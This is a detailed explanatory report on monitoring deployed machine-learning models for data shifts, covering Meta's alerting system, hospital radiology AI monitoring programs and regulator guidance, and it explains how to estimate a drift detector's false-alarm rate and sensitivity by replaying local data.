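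Meta's first alert notified the engineer on call when the share of recorded values for any feature fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

The number of features is part of the difficulty, since a Meta data set can have tens of thousands. Shankar and colleagues describe one option, which is to set limits for each feature at the mean of its last seven daily values plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, limits of three standard deviations should produce a false alarm on 0.3% of days. But seven values give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so the true rate is about 3%. With 10,000 features, that is about 310 false alarms a day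 instead of 27. Differences between weekdays and weekends add to the problem.

According to Shankar and colleagues, engineers at Google and Meta found that alerts based on the distance between the whole distributions of old and new data raised too many false alarms, especially in data sets with many features.

Meta's newer system, GATE, compares each day with several individual earlier days, so it can account for weekly patterns. It also monitors correlated features as groups, which reduces alerts. Engineers can still trace an alert to the original features, which matters because a bug usually breaks only one of them.

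### How Meta decides that an alarm was correct

Shankar and colleagues count a day's data as corrupted if a model retrained on it then performs worse by more than a limit that engineers choose for each model, such as accuracy 5% below the average for the previous seven days. An alarm about a large shift therefore counts as false if performance doesn't change, whereas most benchmarks would count it as a correct detection. An unrelated drop in accuracy could also make a false alarm look correct.

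This definition suits a company that learns within hours or days whether a user clicked on something, but not a hospital that waits months for a diagnosis. Even at Meta, the definition is easiest to apply to past data. If an alarm stops engineers from releasing a model, they can't see how it would have performed unless they also run it in the background.

In a case study with Instagram data, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier published method. The practical value of that gain depends on how precise the earlier method was. Suppose one day in 30 has corrupted data, and a detector catches 90% of those days but also raises an alarm on 10% of normal days. About 24% of its alarms are correct. A 2.1-fold gain would raise this to about 50%, and if the detector still caught as many corrupted days, false alarms would fall from about one every ten days to about one a month.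 If precision started at 5%, the same gain would raise it to 10.5%, and nearly nine in ten alarms would still be false.

### Interviews with engineers

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of 18 engineers, found similar problems at other companies. Half of the engineers described continuously monitoring their models' inputs or outputs. They found simple checks useful, such as those for missing or impossible values. More complex checks were harder to set up, and one engineer said that nobody knew how to set the alert thresholds.

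Two engineers complained that alerts from commercial monitoring services had not prevented failures. One of them used the monitoring data mainly to explain afterwards why performance had dropped. Ten engineers described a shared queue of faults, which often held more than the team could deal with in time.

One engineer's team avoided some of this work by retraining its model every day, so that an outdated model would stay in use for no more than a day. None of the interviewees had a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain. Meta's experience shows the risk of relying on frequent retraining.

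*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that the main themes were clear by the 16th interview. This makes it less likely that the study missed a common problem, but interviews can't establish how many alerts were false.

### Hospitals that rely on complaints

Most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

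Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the US for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. Monitoring most often meant comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, and statistical monitoring was much rarer. Getting users to record errors consistently was also hard, because it added to their work.

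Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) note in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied on user complaints to find failing models. By the time someone notices a wrong result, it may already have affected patients and damaged users' trust. They recommend adding automatic monitoring, but warn that it can respond to statistically significant changes that have no clinical importance.

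### Seventeen programs at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging programs it developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook and colleagues describe automatic alerts for technical failures and a weekly review that uses control charts and statistical tests such as the KS test. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results.

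Cook and colleagues describe several problems that showed up in simple counts. Weekly runs fell to zero for two programs. In one case, someone had changed the text description of an MRI series, so the software no longer sent those images to the program. In the other, a change to the technical infrastructure had cut off a program that outlines the prostate, and the clinic retired the program because it had an alternative. An unusual peak in radiologists' responses to one program came from a new user who was responding to the wrong program's results.

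Most of the programs run too rarely for a statistical test to find small shifts quickly. The table shows how long five of them would take to collect 1,560 cases, the number needed on each side of the comparison to detect a rise in a recorded group's share from 50% to 55%. The times assume that every run is a different patient, so they are too short for programs that process several series per patient.

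| Program | Average runs a week | Chance of a week with no runs | Time to collect 1,560 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body composition | 8,158 | Almost zero | 1.3 days |
| Alignment of PET with CT or MRI | 648 | Almost zero | 2.4 weeks |
| Mapping of nerve fibres (tractography) | 29 | Almost zero | 1 year |
| Kidney and liver volumes | 16 | Almost zero | 2 years |
| Processing of multi-energy CT | 3 | 5% | 10 years |

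If runs arrive independently, as the third column assumes, even one weekday without tractography runs would be suspicious, so a daily check of run counts could find a break in routing well before the weekly review. The multi-energy program would normally have two or three weeks a year without runs.

The clinic's weekly monitoring also raises an alert when a continuous variable, such as slice thickness, falls outside the range seen before. How often this happens by chance depends on whether the range is updated. If 1,000 scans set a fixed range and nothing changes, about 0.2% of new scans will fall outside it, or about 16 a week for each variable monitored in the body composition program. If the range widens with each new extreme, the average falls to about four scans per variable in the first week and one in the second.

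Weekly monitoring did not explain the scanner failures described earlier. Cook and colleagues do not report how many alarms there were, what share were false, or how long the alarms took to resolve.

Stanford Health Care also monitors AI systems in live use. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans that specify what to measure, when to review it, who should respond and what they should do. Giving each alarm a planned response and a person responsible for it addresses part of the alert fatigue problem. The abstract gives no alarm counts.

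### A vendor's rule for mammography scores

Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed 36,581 results from live use at four US centres. The researchers all work for Therapixel, which makes the tool. It gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated the correlation between the histogram of each centre's scores and a reference histogram, and proposed an alarm if the correlation fell below 0.95.

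The researchers concluded that the tool had behaved as expected at every centre. But at one centre, the correlation in the worst month was 0.923, so their rule would have raised at least one alarm. They did not explain what happened that month. They also chose the threshold after seeing these data, so the results can't provide an independent estimate of its false-alarm rate.

The study imitated a malfunction by comparing each centre with the wrong reference, such as one for another manufacturer's machines. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.83, so the rule would have caught all four mismatches. A chi-square test caught only two. With thousands of exams, the test should detect differences that large, so it may have been run on percentages as if they were counts, which would treat each centre as having only 100 exams.

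The correlation rule could miss smaller changes. Suppose the shares of scores 1 to 10 are 20%, 18%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 2%. If the three highest scores become 50% more common, rising from 11% to 16.5% of exams, and the others shrink in proportion, the correlation is still 0.986. If those scores led to further tests, 50% more women would be recalled without an alarm. Counting high scores directly would detect the rise with about 610 exams in each of the two samples compared.

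### A simulated service at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system in which each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The test was a simulation using two commercial AI products and past chest X-rays, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another. They also cite the programs at the Mayo Clinic and Stanford, and one at Unilabs that tracks technical reliability and how readers use AI.

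The system flagged 78 of the 898 images from the first trust as unusual. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real quality issues, such as poor positioning or an implant, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%. The system's threshold was set so that nearly 10% of the images would exceed it, regardless of quality. Without checking some of the other 820 images, we can't know how many problems the system missed, or whether the flagged images were worse than the rest. If the system flagged the same share of the 131 images a day in the Mississauga data, staff would have about 11 to check every day.

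The researchers also used CUSUM charts to check whether each product had begun to report any finding more or less often, after adjusting for age and sex. Four charts raised an alarm, and nobody confirmed a cause for any of them. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the study, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, with separate charts for increases and decreases, there would be 80 charts and an average of four alarms by chance.

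Luis and colleagues suggest that the small number of alarms could help avoid alert fatigue, but charts that raise few alarms may also miss real changes, and the study included no known shift for them to detect. Images took an average of 20 seconds to appear on the dashboard after being received, which is a measure of processing speed rather than detection delay.

The system also tracked how often human readers agreed with the AI. At the second trust, agreement rose over ten sessions from about 70% to just over 80% (p = 0.02 in a regression model), although no individual reader's CUSUM chart raised an alarm. Luis and colleagues note that the readers may have learned when to trust the AI or begun to trust it too much. A hospital that used agreement in place of the correct diagnosis could therefore mistake growing overreliance for an improvement in the model.

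### What regulators ask for

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. The group recommends setting warning and action thresholds in advance, according to the possible harm to patients. A threshold might be a certain fall in AUC or a certain number of patients whose treatment would change.

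The paper sets no false-alarm rate, maximum detection delay or minimum sample size, so two manufacturers could follow its advice and have very different chances of noticing the same fault. It describes an abrupt change as one that appears within days or weeks and a gradual one as taking perhaps five to ten years, but it doesn't say how soon either should be detected.

Rotalinti and colleagues explain that manufacturers are mainly responsible for monitoring, while regulators enforce it through audits and other obligations. They also describe the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out how it expects to modify a model, how it will test the changes, and how it will reverse an update that makes the model worse. They mention no detection or false-alarm rate that such a plan must meet.

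*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), a study with a contributor from the FDA's medical devices centre, argues that average performance is not necessarily the best thing to monitor. Monitoring can also aim to limit how many patients a faulty model affects, which depends on how quickly the fault is detected. At 131 images a day, if a monitor takes 30 days to detect a fault, the model will process about 3,900 images before then.

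Even outcome labels can mislead once doctors act on a model's predictions. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose warnings lead to earlier treatment. If the treatment prevents sepsis, a correct warning may look like a false positive in the records, and a monitor could then report a loss of accuracy.

Professional guidance gives little more detail about error rates. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* calls for routine monitoring and acknowledges that this requires funding and expertise. Chow and colleagues cite a joint statement in which several radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring but recommend a review at least once a year. If reviews were only yearly, a fault that began at a random time would last six months on average before the next review.

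### Why missed shifts stay unknown

Suppose a hospital investigates every alarm from its shift monitor for a year and finds 6 real shifts and 18 false alarms. The monitor raised 1.5 false alarms a month, and 25% of its alarms were correct. Its sensitivity was 75% if it missed two other shifts and 25% if it missed 18, but the record of alarms would be the same in either case. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital would also have to look for shifts in periods without an alarm.

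Meta can count false alarms and missed shifts more easily than a hospital because it can check how a retrained model performed whether or not there was an alarm. The reports from the Mayo Clinic and Therapixel don't give both the number of false alarms per month and the number of missed shifts. Searches of PubMed, a preprint server and the web for known monitoring programs found no hospital report with both figures, but one may exist because the searches did not cover alarm statistics in general.

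Changes to a monitor also make its record harder to interpret. If staff raise the threshold in July because of too many false alarms, the year's results come from two different detectors. If they silence an alert, as Meta's engineers did, and a later fault is missed, the miss may be due more to the silencing than to the detector's sensitivity.

Few organisations publish their experience with monitoring systems in operation. Cook and colleagues found few, if any, articles about practical experience with monitoring radiology AI. Chow and colleagues cite a review in which opinion papers and simulations outnumbered studies of real use. Companies have little incentive to publish failures that could embarrass them or discourage customers.

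Missed shifts can become impossible to study if a hospital deletes its monitoring data too soon. The FAMOS platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost the second trust's image and prediction data because they tried to extract them too late. Staff at the Mayo Clinic could trace the scanner failures at the annual review because they still had the image settings from months of successful and failed runs.

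## Measuring a detector's error rates on local data

A hospital that has kept its images can estimate a detector's error rates before relying on it. In a replay study, staff run the detector over past data in the original order, as if each week were the current one, and count the alarms in periods they believe were normal. They then add artificial shifts of known size to the same data, keeping the real patients, seasons and repeat visits, and measure how often and how quickly the detector responds.

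### Replays in disease surveillance

Researchers have long used this method to test systems that look for outbreaks in daily patient counts. In *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics*, Zheng, Woodall and colleagues (2018) added a simulated influenza epidemic to two years of outpatient records from veterans' clinics in Maryland. They ran each detector on the records with and without the epidemic. Any alarm without the epidemic was false, and an alarm with the epidemic counted as a detection only if it didn't also occur without it. They repeated the test with the epidemic starting in each week of the year.

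Comparing the two versions matters because a long shift often contains a false alarm. At a daily false-alarm rate of 1%, 28% of 32-day outbreaks would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent across days. Counting any alarm during an outbreak as a detection would credit the detector with finding those outbreaks.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, with cases identified by diagnosis codes, a method that used two to four years of seasonal data detected the epidemic 14 to 16 days sooner than one that used only the past week. With a more precise case definition, it was about 5 days sooner. But a 1% rate means only three or four false alarms a year, and four in 365 days are compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 2.8%. Zheng and colleagues also ran both methods on data from the summer of 2009, when a real influenza pandemic reached Baltimore. The seasonal method raised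 more correct alarms, but both methods detected the first peak at the same time because it was so large.

In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 different outbreaks to counts from nine emergency departments around Seattle. With thresholds that gave one alert per 100 days, the best of six methods found 54% of the outbreaks. It caught a one-day doubling of influenza-like illness 84% of the time, but a rise of 57% only 46% of the time.

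These detection rates apply to patient counts and can't be transferred to images, but a hospital can use the same procedure.

### A department with 500 images a week

Suppose an X-ray department has four years (208 weeks) of stored images. It leaves out any images the developers used for training and runs the current version of its model on the rest, so that past model updates don't look like shifts.

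The department uses the first year of data as the reference. It compares each later week with the five weeks around the same date in that year, about 2,500 images, to match the season. Each monitoring window is one calendar week, so every window covers the same days of the week. The test statistic is the largest KS gap among the model's 14 outputs.

A textbook critical value would be risky, since thresholds that Prati and de Faria set on resampled data gave false alarms in most runs when the records were in their original order. The department instead calculates the statistic for each of the 104 weeks in years two and three and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest value. If later weeks resemble these, a new week has a 5/105 (4.8%) chance of exceeding the threshold, or about 2.5 false alarms a year.

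That figure is an average over all the histories the department might have had. For a threshold based on one history, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 1.6% and 9.6%, even if the weeks are independent. The error persists because the department applies the same threshold to every future week. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) adds that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when they lengthen the average run between false alarms.

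*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) and *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) both recommend at least 100 reference samples for industrial control charts. At one sample a week, this department would need almost two years to collect that many. The 2021 paper also tries wider limits to compensate for having few reference samples, but these make real changes harder to detect.

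### Adding a new scanner and new patients

The department keeps the fourth year of data for testing. It expects to replace its scanners, so it obtains images from a sister hospital that already uses the new model. It swaps these in for 10% of each week's images to imitate the first new machine, and for 50% to imitate a later stage. It matches patients from the two hospitals by age, sex and ward, but they may still differ in other ways, so it repeats the test with images from the sister hospital's old scanners. If these cause as many alarms as the new scanners' images, the detector is probably responding to something other than the new machine.

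To simulate a change in patients, the department imagines a contract with a group of care homes that adds 50 images a week of people over 80, raising that age group's share from 20% to 27%. Staff take these images from the archive, avoiding any in the reference data, and add them in batches because patients from one care home tend to arrive together.

The added images should go through the same import and filtering steps as ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues similarly reduced their simulated epidemic by the share of cases their record search would miss. Copying a real event also helps. *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, a study of China's outbreak alert system, inserts scaled copies of six real outbreaks into the daily counts and skips months that already contain a known event.

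The department starts each shift in 40 different weeks and follows it for 12 weeks each time. It chooses the 12-week deadline in advance, based on how long it could tolerate an undetected fault.

### Documented past changes

As a second check, staff list past changes from maintenance logs and software records before they look at the alarms. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a suitable event at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the latest LDH blood test value, one input to a model that predicts hospital admissions. The team reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction, to see how the shift affected its predictions. Replaying the data through another detector could test whether it finds the same change.

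A detector's score depends on when the shift is assumed to have started. When Merkow and colleagues moved the assumed start of the pandemic shift from 10 March to 30 days later, three daily windows that had counted as detections became false alarms.

Official records can also miss the beginning of an event. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of the Performances of an Algorithm* is a study of cattle deaths in France. The researchers considered using the 2008–2009 bluetongue epidemics as a test, but they suspected that farmers and vets had overlooked many early cases, so they added simulated outbreaks to the historical data instead.

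### What to report

The results in this table are invented, but the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from them. Ordinary weeks contain no added shift, so any alarm in those weeks counts as false.

| Data | Number tested | Alarm in the first week | Range for that rate | Alarm within 12 weeks | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks in year four | 52 | 3 (6%) | 1–16% | – | – |
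| New scanner, 50% of images | 40 | 32 (80%) | 64–91% | 40 | 1 week |
| New scanner, 10% of images | 40 | 4 (10%) | 3–24% | 25 | 9 weeks |
| Care home patients | 40 | 10 (25%) | 13–41% | 38 | 3 weeks |
| Documented changes | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1–91% | 2 | 3 weeks |

The ranges assume independent results, so they are probably too narrow. The 12-week results are even less certain than results from 40 separate trials would be, because the trials share most of their weeks.

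The median delays include the 15 times the detector missed the first new scanner, with each miss counted as a longer delay than any detection. An earlier version of the Maryland replay, *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, had no misses because it followed each epidemic for 80 days, which was long enough for at least one correct alarm every time.

The department should also state the smallest shift that the detector finds reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests models for unequal error rates in simulated patient records, shows why. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had so few patients that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more, so the result was not evidence that the model worked equally well at every age.

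### How little a quiet period proves

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of p per test and the tests are independent, the chance of no alarm in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests with no alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/n.

| Tests without an alarm | Highest compatible false-alarm rate | Time for daily tests | Time for weekly tests |
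|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 month | 7 months |
| 52 | 5.6% | 7 weeks | 1 year |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 months | 2 years |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 months | Almost 6 years |

A month of daily tests without an alarm doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of about one every 11 days. To show that the rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 days without an alarm, and a single false alarm raises the requirement to 473 days. If neighbouring days are so similar that three give only as much information as one independent day, the hospital needs about 900 days instead of 300.

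Singh recorded no false alarms from some detectors in five simulated runs of 30 days. Those 150 independent days rule out only daily false-alarm rates above 2%. The 234 quiet windows in the Massachusetts X-ray study cover only about eight separate 30-day periods, so the share of such periods with false alarms could be as high as 31%.

To address this problem, the department can use more years of data or combine its results with those of similar hospitals, if their patients and equipment vary in similar ways. Testing every day instead of every week wouldn't solve it, because tests on smaller daily windows would be less sensitive, and overlapping weekly windows would mostly contain the same images.

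### How many alarms are real

Even accurate error rates don't directly give the share of alarms that are real, because this also depends on how common shifts are. If a shift is present in a fraction π of weeks, sensitivity is s and the weekly false-alarm rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a shift is present in 1 week out of 100, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 weeks, the detector raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 14% of its alarms are correct. The next table shows how this percentage changes with different inputs.

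| Change | Weeks with a shift | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Shifts are more common | 1 in 20 | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| Shifts are rarer | 1 in 500 | 80% | 5% | 3% |
| The detector never misses | 1 in 100 | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| The detector misses most shifts | 1 in 100 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Fewer false alarms, same sensitivity | 1 in 100 | 80% | 1% | 45% |
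| Stricter threshold, same data | 1 in 100 | 59% | 1% | 37% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms to a fifth would roughly triple it. However, a stricter threshold also makes the detector miss more shifts, as in the last row, which was calculated assuming a normally distributed test statistic. Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed shift would do. At the original settings, the department would investigate about three alarms a year, which may be an acceptable workload even if most are false.

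The frequency of shifts is the hardest input to estimate, because the log of past changes is incomplete. The frequency also depends on how the department counts a lasting change. If one permanent shift occurs every two years and the detector always finds it eventually, the department gets one real alarm for about five false ones, so 16% of alarms are real.

Another option is to require alarms in two consecutive weeks. If weeks are independent and the shift lasts, this lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.25% and sensitivity to 64%, and 72% of the double alarms are real. The gain is smaller if false alarms come in clusters. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, a study of England's disease surveillance, requires three consecutive days of alarms but measures the delay to the first of them. Someone using the rule in real time would not know it had been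 met until two days later.

### Faults in the replay itself

Weeks labeled "normal" may contain unnoticed faults. Suppose a faulty setting went unnoticed for eight weeks of year two and produced the eight highest values of the test statistic. The department's threshold, the fifth-highest value, would then lie among them. Ordinary weeks would almost never trigger an alarm, but if the same fault returned, the detector would miss it in nearly half the weeks. An unnoticed fault in year four would instead raise the measured false-alarm rate, because correct alarms would count as false. Jackson and colleagues reported an "alert rate" instead of a false-positive rate because their real patient counts included influenza epidemics and probably other outbreaks.

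*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitored language models for a decline during long conversations, but performance also collapsed in the conversations that were supposed to be stable. In most set-ups, no threshold on one of the measures could keep false alarms to the 5% target.

Staff can remove weeks with a known fault from the normal data, but only if they can document the fault without using the detector. If they remove a week because it triggered an alarm, the measured false-alarm rate will be too low.

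A second mistake is to test a threshold on the data used to set it. If the threshold is the fifth-highest of the department's 104 weekly values, exactly four weeks exceed it however unstable the data are, so counting alarms in those 104 weeks can't measure the false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* sets its thresholds on one group of simulated streams and scores the detectors on others. In another experiment, the study of long conversations likewise used 2,000 shuffled streams to set thresholds and another 2,000 to check them. The best detection rate in that experiment was 6.7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate it allowed. A department that tries ten detectors on year four and keeps the best one also needs data from another period to estimate that detector's error rates, because it used year four to choose the detector.

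The added shifts can also favour the detector. Zamzmi and colleagues considered image features learned from both the intended kind of image and the wrong kinds, then simulated a shift by adding images of the wrong kind. This is a fair test for a hospital worried about misrouted images, but weak evidence that the detector would notice a new scanner. It helps if someone other than the developer chooses the shifts. In *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data*, the researchers found too few recorded outbreaks to test their methods, so they designed simulated outbreaks with the epidemiologists who would use the system each week.

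### Running the detector silently

A replay can also miss faults in the live data feed, because staff may have since corrected the archive or some archived images may never have reached the model. Running the detector on live data without acting on its alarms can expose these faults. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a similar silent period for the models, before doctors see any results. The platform records each input, output, time and model version, and these records also provide the data for later replays. If a model later breaches a performance limit, it goes back to silent testing, and the hospital returns to an earlier version if the problem persists.

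Running the detector silently for six months would give the department only 26 more weekly tests. Even if none of them produced an alarm, those 26 tests alone would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 11%.
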